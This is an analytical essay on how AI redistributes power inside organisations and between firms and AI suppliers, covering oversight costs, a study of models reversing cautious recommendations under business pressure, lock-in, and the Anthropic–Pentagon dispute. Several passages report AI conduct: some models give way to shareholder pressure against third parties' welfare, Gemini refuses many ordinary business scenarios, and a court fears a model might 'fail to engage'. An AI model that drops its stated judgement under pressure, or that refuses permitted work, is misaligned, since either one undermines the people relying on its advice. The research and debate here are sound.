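*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident about their own information than because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A confident prediction could therefore lead participants to check a claim less carefully even when they gave that prediction too little weight.

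On these results, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would also see its prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases this way, and showing people the predictions for the uncertain ones added a negligible amount.

This is an argument, based on accuracy alone, for giving software formal authority over some decisions. It is fairly persuasive for fact-checking, where a claim is true or false, but weaker for decisions about a promotion or a factory closure, where people disagree about what the organisation should aim for and there is no set of correct answers to check against.

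In other settings, researchers have found that people rely too much on AI advice, and have tried to correct this by explaining the advice or showing how confident the AI is. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the problem has persisted partly because these remedies address how individuals think but not the conditions they work in, such as their incentives.

### The cost of careful oversight

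In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued that more reliable AI makes careful human oversight more expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that when AI rarely fails, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on work that was already correct, so an employer has to pay them more to stay vigilant.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that checking a case carefully takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always catches the AI's mistake if there is one. A missed mistake costs the firm $1,000. The firm can't see how hard the reviewer tried, only whether the final decision was right, and it pays the reviewer a bonus whenever it was.

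If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything still earns the bonus 90% of the time. Checking carefully raises her chance of earning it by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to justify $1 of effort. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $100.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per case | Loss that review prevents per case | Firm's cheaper choice | Cost to the firm per case |
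|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | Pay for review | $10 |
| 5% | $20 | $50 | Pay for review | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $10 | Skip review | $10 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | Skip review | $1 |

In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon said the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". At an AI error rate of 1%, a dollar of review effort would prevent $10 of losses, but the firm skips the review because motivating people to do it costs too much. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% makes the firm worse off. According to Wharton, rational leaders may respond by delaying better AI, relying on AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

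In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied how an organisation should divide decisions between people and AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* illustrates the problem behind that work with human resources managers who put less effort into finding outstanding candidates once an AI system has too much authority.

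An organisation might also keep its human reviewers without paying for careful review. Regulators and customers would still see a human in the process, but the AI would in effect make the decisions.

This problem depends on the firm being unable to tell a careful reviewer from a lucky one. The firm could plant known mistakes in the queue and pay reviewers for each one they find. If one case in ten contained a planted mistake, a $10 bonus for each would be enough, however rare real mistakes became. The bonuses would cost an average of $1 per case, plus the cost of creating the planted mistakes. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases and somebody knows the right answers in advance. Many reviewers also care about their work or could lose a professional licence, so employers may not need to rely on bonuses alone. Another remedy, which Wharton suggests, is to use AI that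 is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for mistakes.

### Who gains inside the organisation

If the loan officer loses real authority, it doesn't necessarily go to the chief executive. Earlier technologies moved decisions both up and down the hierarchy. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) tested a theory of "management by exception", in which staff solve the problems they can and pass the difficult ones up to their managers. Technology that makes information easier to get lets staff solve more problems themselves, while technology that makes communication easier lets them pass more problems up.

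Data on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries fit the theory. Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy in firms with better planning software, and production workers had more in firms with better design and manufacturing software. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with data networks.

AI can help junior staff make more decisions themselves, or help head office make decisions for them. A language model that answers technical questions could help a junior employee work without relying on her supervisor. The same model could summarise thousands of reports for head office, which could then make decisions it used to leave to branch managers because it lacked the time to read the reports.

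On balance, evidence links predictive software to more centralised decision-making. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a US Census Bureau working paper, examined more than 25,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015. At plants where headquarters decided which data to gather, fewer decisions were delegated and employees were more aware of numerical targets. It isn't clear which caused which, since firms that already ran their plants from the centre may have been keener to collect data on them.

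The way an organisation's parts fit together also matters. In a modular organisation, each part's work has value even if another part makes mistakes. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) compares two online retailers. Amazon's customers may buy a recommended product that isn't their best match, so stocking it is still useful. StitchFix chooses clothes and posts them to its customers, and if a customer sends them back, buying and shipping them achieved nothing.

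In the model, one person decides what to recommend and another decides what to stock. Without AI, the retailer recommends its most popular product to everyone, which makes stocking easy. AI improves the recommendations but also makes them vary, so the person in charge of stock can no longer guess them. Suppose that a right recommendation is worth 4 to a modular retailer and matching stock is worth 2, while a non-modular retailer earns 10 if both are right and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the most popular product is right half of the time. With these invented values, the model gives the following average returns:

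| | No AI | AI, without coordination | AI, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular retailer | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Non-modular retailer | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A modular organisation can gain from AI even if each department uses it separately. A non-modular one gains nothing at first, but has the most to gain once someone coordinates its decisions. Staff could coordinate by talking to each other, or headquarters could give orders. The model doesn't determine which, because everyone in it wants the same thing. In a real company, managers could well use the need for coordination as a reason to take decisions away from departments.

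Executives may also know less about their organisations than they think. *How AI is reorganizing power within our organizations* (Pollicino, 2026) cites a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG in which more than half of workers used AI without telling their employers. A manager who approves a report may therefore be approving a language model's judgement without realising it. Pollicino makes the broader claim that AI reorganises power inside organisations without anyone declaring it. This is plausible, but his article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure who gains power.

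Park also suggests that managers who disagree about a difficult trade-off, such as safety against speed, may hand the decision to an AI system to avoid an argument. The system's recommendation would then work as a tie-breaker, and whoever chose the system and wrote its instructions would gain at the expense of colleagues who might have won the argument. Park offers this as a question for future research and doesn't test it.

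### What the supplier has already settled

Some of the real authority might lie outside the organisation, with the supplier of its language model. After a model's initial training, the supplier trains it further to follow instructions and to behave in ways the supplier considers safe, honest and harmless, a process often called alignment. The company using the model can write instructions for it, and its staff can choose how to phrase their questions, but neither can redo the supplier's training. Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements asked how much control this leaves them over the model's behaviour.

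Park defines a system's behavioural feasible set as the range of recommendations that it can realistically produce under the limits set by its supplier. Suppose that someone asks a model to choose between a cautious option and a profitable one, many times over and in neutral words. Call the share of cautious answers *p₀*. Changing the instructions or the context moves this share to *p*. The distance between the two is

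d(p‖p₀) = p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The feasible set contains every *p* whose divergence from *p₀* is at most *κ*, the limit on how far the supplier's training lets the model move.

A recommendation reverses when the share of cautious answers falls below one half. The reversal threshold is the smallest *κ* that could allow this:

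d(½‖p₀) = ½·ln(1/(4p₀(1 − p₀)))

If a model chooses the cautious option 90% of the time, the threshold is ½·ln(1/0.36), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The threshold rises to 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If *κ* is below the threshold, then by definition no instruction can change what the model usually recommends.

Nobody outside the supplier can observe *κ*, so Park tested whether recommendations reversed in practice. He wrote 20 business scenarios covering physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, contamination at a food company is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must choose whether to continue production while monitoring the contamination or halt production to find the source.

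Park gave each model every scenario in neutral words and under three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding immediate cost cuts, a crisis that threatened bankruptcy, and competitors gaining an advantage by choosing the profitable option. He took 50 samples in each condition, or 4,000 per model. He counted reversals only in scenarios where a model chose the cautious option at least half the time to begin with.

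| Model | Scenarios with a cautious baseline | Average share of cautious answers at baseline | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 10 of 20 | 49% | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama Instruct | 19 of 20 | 89% | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two Llama models are the same Meta model before and after the further training, so comparing them shows the effect of that training. No such comparison is possible for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Neither reversed in any safety or honesty scenario. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, such as a supplier's workers, where GPT reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude in one.

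In a second study, both Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight business decisions. Park collected 400 rankings from each model. Llama Base put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. For Llama Instruct, the figures were 28% and 42%.

The further training did little to make the rankings more balanced. The score went from about 0.32 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means all groups received equal weight on average and 0.4 means the model gave the same ranking every time. A company that used either version without testing it would adopt priorities it hadn't chosen.

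### Is rigid advice a problem?

Park treats the reluctance to reverse as a limit on legitimate business judgement. But in many of his scenarios, most people outside the company would welcome that reluctance. The profitable options include selling elderly customers more add-ons they don't need and giving stakeholders an artificially precise forecast. An adviser that recommended these whenever shareholders became impatient would be more flexible but also more dangerous.

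A flexible adviser could also increase executives' power over their staff. If an executive wants to postpone a safety inspection and the system agrees with him, he can cite its recommendation to engineers who object. If the system keeps recommending the inspection, the engineers can cite it instead. So the supplier's influence may sometimes limit executives' power.

Park's concern is more convincing for scenarios where reasonable people disagree, such as whether to turn long-term contractors into employees or to require emissions data from every vendor. In these scenarios, the AI supplier's training favours one side of an ordinary business question, and the buyer may not notice.

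Park's experiments leave room to doubt his conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem. Each kind of pressure consisted of a sentence or two, and the models had to answer with a single letter. He kept the prompts simple to observe default behaviour, but a real company could supply its policies, the relevant law and a detailed case for the other option. Some of the pressure also didn't work as intended. When Llama Instruct was told that competitors had already chosen the profitable option, it chose the cautious option more often in nine of the 20 scenarios and less often in five.

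The GPT results are also evidence against using the reversal threshold as a forecast. When the scenarios were worded neutrally, GPT chose the cautious option every time in all 20, which implies a very high threshold. Yet its choice reversed in eight of them under at least one kind of pressure. In five conditions, the cautious answers fell from 50 out of 50 to none. A company that tested GPT only with neutral wording would have greatly underestimated how much pressure could change its answers. Park points out that Llama Instruct reversed less often in scenarios with higher thresholds, but almost any theory would predict that, because a model that starts near 50% needs little pressure to reverse.

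Llama Base's flexibility is also hard to interpret, because it answered almost at random. A fair coin tossed 50 times lands heads fewer than 25 times in about 44% of trials, so even a model that ignored the question would often appear to reverse. Llama Instruct's further training taught it to follow instructions as well as to hold certain values, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the supplier's values. The cautious option was always labelled B, and Park doesn't report swapping the labels, so a preference for the letter could explain some of the results.

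The study is a single-author preprint that used small models. More capable models might respond better to context or resist pressure more firmly. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the scenarios, which suggests that some systems are more restrictive than those he tested.

These experiments had no human participants, so they measure what the systems recommend, not what organisations then do. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, and managers might do the same with recommendations they dislike. A better test would give managers real cases and let them write the system's instructions, then compare their final decisions with those of managers working without the system.

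## Dependence on AI suppliers and the cost of leaving them

A supplier's influence over its model's recommendations matters much less if customers can easily switch to another supplier. A bank that dislikes one model's advice can then try another. So the supplier's power depends on how much each side would lose if the customers left.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more it wants something A can provide, and less dependent the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere.

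Suppose that a bank expects to gain $10 million over the next three years from its current AI system, after paying for it. A rival system would bring in $9 million, but moving to it would cost $4 million. This last amount is a switching cost: what a customer must spend or lose to change supplier. The bank's dependence is then

D = (v − v′) + c

where *v* is the value of the current system, *v′* the value of the best alternative and *c* the switching cost. Here D is (10 − 9) + 4, or $5 million. The supplier could raise its price by almost that much before the bank would do better to leave.

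Suppose also that the supplier makes $3 million in profit from the bank. If other customers are waiting for computing capacity, the supplier could replace most of that profit, so losing the bank would cost it perhaps $0.5 million. If nobody is waiting, it would lose all $3 million. The bank has more to lose in both cases, which gives the supplier the advantage, but a supplier with idle computers has to be more careful.

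Emerson distinguished this imbalance from the total amount of dependence. Two parties that each stand to lose $100 million if their relationship ends are as balanced as two that each stand to lose $100, but they have a much stronger reason to settle a quarrel. He also described how the weaker party could reduce an imbalance by learning to want what the stronger party supplies less, finding other sources, joining forces with others in the same position, or offering the stronger party something it values, such as status.

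Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this thinking to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main statement of resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation depends on a supplier when the input is important, the supplier can decide who gets it and how they use it, and there are few alternatives.

An input can be important because an organisation spends a lot on it, or because work stops without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but little work gets done without it. A cheap model that sorts a hospital's urgent scans may matter more than an expensive one that drafts its newsletters. For AI developers, computing power is important in both senses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the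 first half of 2026, and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

Suppliers of AI models, cloud computing and chips have different kinds of control over their customers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model, within the limits of its contracts. It has much less control over an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. A cloud provider rents out computers in its own data centres, so it can interrupt work under way. A chip maker can refuse new orders, but the chips it has already sold keep working.

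There are fewer alternatives further down the supply chain. A hospital can choose among many models, but most of their developers rent computers from a few cloud companies, which buy chips that mostly come from one manufacturer in Taiwan. A hospital that switches models may therefore still depend on the same cloud and chip companies.

### What suppliers stand to lose

Suppliers of AI models also depend on their customers. Kahn reports from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid according to use. Much of that revenue came under contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

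Anthropic's own spending is much less flexible. By the end of September it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. It can meet them only by growing quickly, and would be in serious trouble if many customers left at once.

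Customers know they can leave their AI suppliers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good.

But a typical customer cannot use this threat alone. If a supplier has 1,000 equal customers, each provides 0.1% of its revenue, so losing one hardly affects it. The customer that leaves might need months to rebuild its systems. Customers could gain a lot of power by negotiating together, which is Emerson's remedy of joining forces, but they are often competitors and may not trust each other.

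Anthropic also has good reason to make leaving harder. It has offered business customers lower prices for signing multi-year contracts that require minimum spending and can't be cancelled. Kahn puts its outstanding contracted sales at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than its revenue for the previous six months. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said that one of Anthropic's main hurdles was to integrate so deeply into its customers' businesses that switching would be almost impossible.

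### How dependence hardens

An organisation that has just started using an AI system can usually stop without much trouble, but stopping becomes harder as the organisation builds other things around the system.

Engineers first integrate the system by connecting it to the organisation's databases, writing instructions that suit one model, and testing the results. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so they have to repeat much of the testing even if connecting the new model takes only an afternoon.

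Data can also tie a customer to its supplier. Many systems search documents by converting each one into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Different models produce embeddings that aren't comparable, so a company that changes its embedding model has to convert its documents again, which is usually cheap. Losing years of corrections and case notes costs more, and this can happen when the supplier's software stores them in a format no rival's software can read. A customer that pays a supplier to adapt a private model to its cases can usually keep the cases when it leaves, but not the adapted model.

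Staff then learn how to use the system. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the gain from AI came after months of practice. Some of that practice would be useful with any coding tool, but some of it is learning what one particular tool gets wrong.

The cost of leaving a supplier doesn't always rise. Programs called gateways let a customer reach many models through one connection, and AI is quite good at rewriting software to work with a new supplier. An organisation that plans from the start to be able to switch can keep the cost fairly low.

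Customers who foresee lock-in can also demand compensation in advance. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), describe markets in which suppliers offer bargains to attract customers and raise prices once the customers can't easily leave. If several suppliers compete for the bank in the example and everyone expects the winner to charge an extra $4 million later, competition might force them to offer a discount of about $4 million now. The bank would then lose little money overall, but its borrowers would get no discount, and the low introductory price wouldn't stop real authority from moving to the supplier.

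### When people lose the skill to do without

An organisation can also become dependent because its staff forget how to do the work. The best-known measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to point out possible growths. It compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

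The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, it can't establish that three months of AI made experienced doctors much worse. Something else that changed between the two periods, such as workload, could explain the fall. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if their skill hadn't changed.

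Another reason for doubt is that when doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. In randomised trials, AI usually increases detection. Perhaps the doctors lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in workload or in the patients seems at least as likely. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts, or whether practice without AI would reverse it.

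If doctors lose skill this way, hospitals become more dependent on AI, though not necessarily on one supplier. A hospital whose doctors can no longer find growths unaided could still switch to another supplier, but it couldn't stop using AI altogether. This matters most if all the suppliers raise their prices or fail at the same time. Regular practice without AI could preserve the doctors' skill, but the hospital would have to pay for that practice before it needed to work without AI.

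### Why users can get stuck together

An organisation's cost of leaving a supplier can depend on what other organisations use, as well as on its own choices. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how this could trap a whole market. "Increasing returns" here means that a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it.

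In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Suppose half of them get 3 more units of benefit from A than from B, and the other half get 3 more from B. Each person also gets 1 unit for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose.

At first, everyone follows their own preference, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. But once A leads by 4, even people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens for B if it gets 4 ahead. With these numbers, the market settles on one technology after 16 adopters on average, and at the start each technology is equally likely to win.

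The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. Nobody ever chooses B, although after more than 30 adoptions it would have been worth more than A after the same number.

Popular AI systems have some of these advantages. More people know how to use them, more software works with them, and their developers have more money to train the next version. But in Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once, and the technologies change only through adoption. Businesses buying AI can choose again every month, and a new release may be better for everyone than the current leader. Arthur's model therefore fits a chatbot subscription less well than it fits a shared system that an industry has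 spent years building around.

In an example of the first kind, with invented numbers, ten hospitals exchange patient records through system A. It is worth 1 to each hospital, plus 0.4 for every hospital that uses it, so each gets 5. System B is worth 3, plus the same 0.4 per hospital using it, but switching costs 1. If all ten switched, each would get 3 + 4 − 1, or 6. The table shows what one hospital gets, depending on how many others have switched.

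| Other hospitals that have switched | This hospital stays with A | This hospital switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

A hospital that leaves on its own falls from 5 to 2.4, so none leave, even though they would all gain by leaving together. This is called lock-in, where users stay with a system they wouldn't choose afresh because they would lose too much by leaving.

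It is also a coordination failure. In the layoff model, automating more was a dominant strategy, but here a hospital's best choice depends on what the others do. It should switch if it expects at least four of them to switch, and otherwise stay. Once all ten have moved to B, none wants to go back, so the only difficulty is getting the first four to move.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), doubted that markets often stay stuck like this, because someone can usually profit by getting them out. B's supplier could pay the first four hospitals to switch. It would have to pay them slightly more than 2.6, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2, a total of just over 5.6, and the other six would then follow without payment. If the supplier later charged all ten hospitals 0.6 each, it would recover the money and they would all still be better off than before.

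This is a good objection where a rich company owns the better system, but a weaker one where that system is an open standard or a free model, since there may be no one who can recover the cost of promoting it. A's supplier could also offer discounts to the hospitals most likely to leave.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In 2026, OpenAI tried to withdraw its models from Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. Cursor's users can choose among models from several developers. Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August.

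Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no future models before then. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI described the November date as the maximum notice the contract provided.

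Cursor looked able to cope with losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could also keep using the models by paying OpenAI directly or going through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

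The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November, the day it was due to end. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build, after xAI's models, on 30 November, although Truell said it was "continuing to double down" on letting users choose. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the agreement includes stronger protections on how people use the models and their outputs, but that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

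Going by Truell's 5% figure, Cursor could probably do without OpenAI's existing models, though he had an obvious reason to play down the loss. The figure is also little guide to the effect of losing future models. If Astra turned out to be much better than its rivals, developers who wanted it might leave for Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. IDC (2026) wrote at the time that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive instrument. It also expected the withdrawal to push SpaceX to build up Grok as a rival, which could make OpenAI's customers less dependent on it.

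OpenAI could presumably have survived without Cursor too, but it had something to gain by staying. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation by the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its own stock market listing, while SpaceX wanted to protect a product that had cost it $60 billion. Nobody has confirmed either motive. Both sides got something, so the agreement doesn't show which needed it more.

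The case probably applies better to customers that already use several suppliers than to most organisations, because Cursor had built its product around a choice of models. A company that had built everything around OpenAI's models would have had less than three months to rebuild it. The feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also makes it hard to tell from this case how OpenAI would treat an ordinary customer.

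### Anthropic and the Department of War

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had powers that no corporate customer has. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't give way, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, or declare the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused, as Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* recounts.

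On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. In early March, the department did so under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.
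- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge said that Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly restricts its products.

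Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

The department doesn't seem to have been ready to do without Claude in February. Hegseth's order allowed up to six months to switch suppliers. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Judge Lin noted that the government had treated the company as essential by threatening to compel supply, and that it was still discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work.

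By 20 November, Michael was saying that the department didn't use Claude for "war activities". If this is accurate, the department replaced Claude for those purposes within about nine months. But he had reason to make the change sound complete, and he didn't say what it had cost or how well the replacements worked.

Anthropic could easily do without the department's direct payments. Its contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), or about 1% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. But the government could also forbid its contractors to use Claude in defence work. Anthropic estimates the lost business at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though the exclusion didn't stop the company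 from raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

So the department had much more power than its purchases would suggest. Resource dependence theory can account for this, because Emerson's rule still works as long as B's dependence includes everything that A can take away, such as permission to sell to others, and not only what the two parties trade. Market shares alone would be a poor guide to any dispute between a supplier and a government.

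Contractors were the companies least able to protect themselves. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its appeal. They could lose access because of a dispute between their supplier and their customer. Developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor were in a similar position, but they could leave more easily.

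Stead and Hobbs describe the dispute as a warning of how AI could concentrate power, but it isn't obvious whether the supplier's power or the customer's is the greater concern. If the department couldn't have replaced Claude, a private company would have decided what the military could do with it. The department apparently could replace it, so Anthropic's refusal may do little to prevent mass surveillance unless other suppliers refuse too. Making suppliers easier to replace reduces their power, but it also weakens any limits they place on a powerful customer.

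### Which layers give lasting leverage

A large market share gives a supplier lasting leverage only if its customers can't find or build an alternative for a long time. Judged only by the market shares that Stead and Hobbs report, the chip manufacturer TSMC, the chip designer Nvidia and the three largest cloud companies would seem to have the most power. The times in this table are rough judgements.

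| Layer | Rivalry | Time to replace a supplier | What the supplier can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | One dominant company | Many years | Future chips |
| Chip design | One leader, with some large customers designing their own | Years | Future chips |
| Cloud computing | A few large companies | Months to move, years to build | Services already running |
| AI models | Several close rivals | Weeks or months for many uses | Hosted models, but not downloaded copies |
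| Software built into daily work | Varies by industry | Months or years | Records, connections and familiar routines |

Chip manufacturing is the hardest to replace. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that efforts to build enough advanced capacity outside Taiwan are at an early stage and may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express. Nvidia's position is a little weaker than its market share suggests, because high prices increase a share measured by value and because cloud companies such as Google and Amazon design their own chips. But these companies also rely on TSMC to make their chips, so switching to them from Nvidia doesn't remove the dependence on Taiwan.

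Cloud companies have a different advantage: several of them also develop AI models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power. But cloud companies also depend on their largest customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business into 2029. A supplier with that much revenue at stake would hesitate to cut off a customer, even a competitor.

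Leadership in models has been much less stable. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to payments data cited by Axios. By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed partly to rivals' models improving relative to Anthropic's. Businesses evidently can move some of their work when a better model appears.

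Open-weight models also limit what the leading AI companies can charge. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best models by about three months on average (*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, 2025). The estimate is a year old and based on benchmarks, which may overstate how well some models do in real work. Even a lag of several months would matter little to a company summarising its invoices, but it might matter a great deal to one defending computer networks against attackers who have the latest model.

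Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Customers don't necessarily spend less, because they use more AI and choose better models. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose twentyfold per developer in nine months. A rising bill can therefore be a sign of dependence, usefulness or both.

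On present evidence, suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing have the most lasting leverage over companies that develop AI. An ordinary employer may have more to fear from the supplier of the software that holds its records and organises its staff's work, even if the model inside that software is easy to replace. Model developers are also trying to supply that software, which is why Rolfes advised Anthropic to embed itself.

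The model layer could still become the strongest one. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to develop better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If one developer did this long before the others, its lead might grow instead of disappearing within months. An open-weight model three months behind could then be much less useful than one is today.

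## When many organisations follow the same system

A supplier can have great influence over a sector even if all its customers could easily leave. If most banks choose the same credit model because it is the best available, whoever adjusts that model changes lending decisions at all of them, even though the banks never agreed to act together. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same model or closely similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farmer has planted the same variety.

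### Ten employers and one screening system

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers. Each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten switch to a shared system that wrongly rejects only 10% of qualified applicants. All ten employers then reject the same one in ten qualified applicants.

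The shared system makes half as many mistakes, so the average applicant receives one wrongful rejection instead of two. But all of the rejections now fall on the same people. The following table shows what happens in between:

| Employers using the shared system | Chance that all ten wrongly reject an applicant |
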